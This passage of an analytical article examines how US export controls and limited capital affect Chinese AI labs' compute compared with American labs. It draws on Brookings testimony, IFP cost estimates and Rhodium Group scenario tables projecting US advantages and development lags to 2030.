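American developers are a poor comparison for Chinese ones because they have more money. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that both export controls and limited capital kept Chinese labs short of compute. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to the version of Chan's testimony that Brookings published.

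Even without US export controls, Alibaba's budget would buy less than a quarter as much compute as Microsoft's at equal chip prices. But the controls may be one reason the budget is so small, since a company has little reason to budget for good chips it can't buy. Money will also affect future progress. The Interconnects newsletter article *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term prospects of open models depend more on economics than on ability.

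Because there is no comparison group, researchers have modelled what China could do if it could buy more chips. IFP estimated that Chinese labs with H200s could build training clusters as capable as American ones for about 50% more money. With the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia wanted to sell to China, they would pay only about 20% more. These estimates suggest that looser controls would remove most of the technical obstacle, leaving money as the main constraint on Chinese companies. They don't measure how much better Chinese models would be, and they assume that Beijing would allow the imports.

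Rhodium Group's scenarios come closer to measuring the effect of policy, though they look ahead instead of back to 2022. In one, Trump lets Chinese companies rent compute through American cloud companies. In the other, Washington cracks down on smuggling and remote access and stops licensing H200s. For 2027, Rhodium puts the American advantage at seven to one under the looser policy and 12 to one under the stricter one. By 2030, the answer depends heavily on Chinese factories:

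| Chinese chip production | US advantage in 2030, looser policy | US advantage in 2030, stricter policy | Extra lag from the stricter policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expands slowly | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 9 months |
| Expands quickly | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 2 to 4 months |

The last column shows the lags that the model gives for Rhodium's ratios. The shorter figure in each range assumes that the two countries share methods, and the longer one assumes that only compute matters. The model works better here than it did for the total lag, because anything that shortens the lag by the same amount under both policies cancels out. Rhodium's work therefore suggests that strict controls could delay Chinese models by some months, and that the delay would be less than half as long if China learned to make enough chips itself.

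Both figures assume that training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, which looks unlikely. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and the top labs can outpace it only if they keep taking a larger share. If their growth slowed to 2.5-fold, Chinese labs would need longer to make up the same deficit. In the version of the model that counts only compute, a lab with 3.5 times less compute would be 16 months behind instead of nine.
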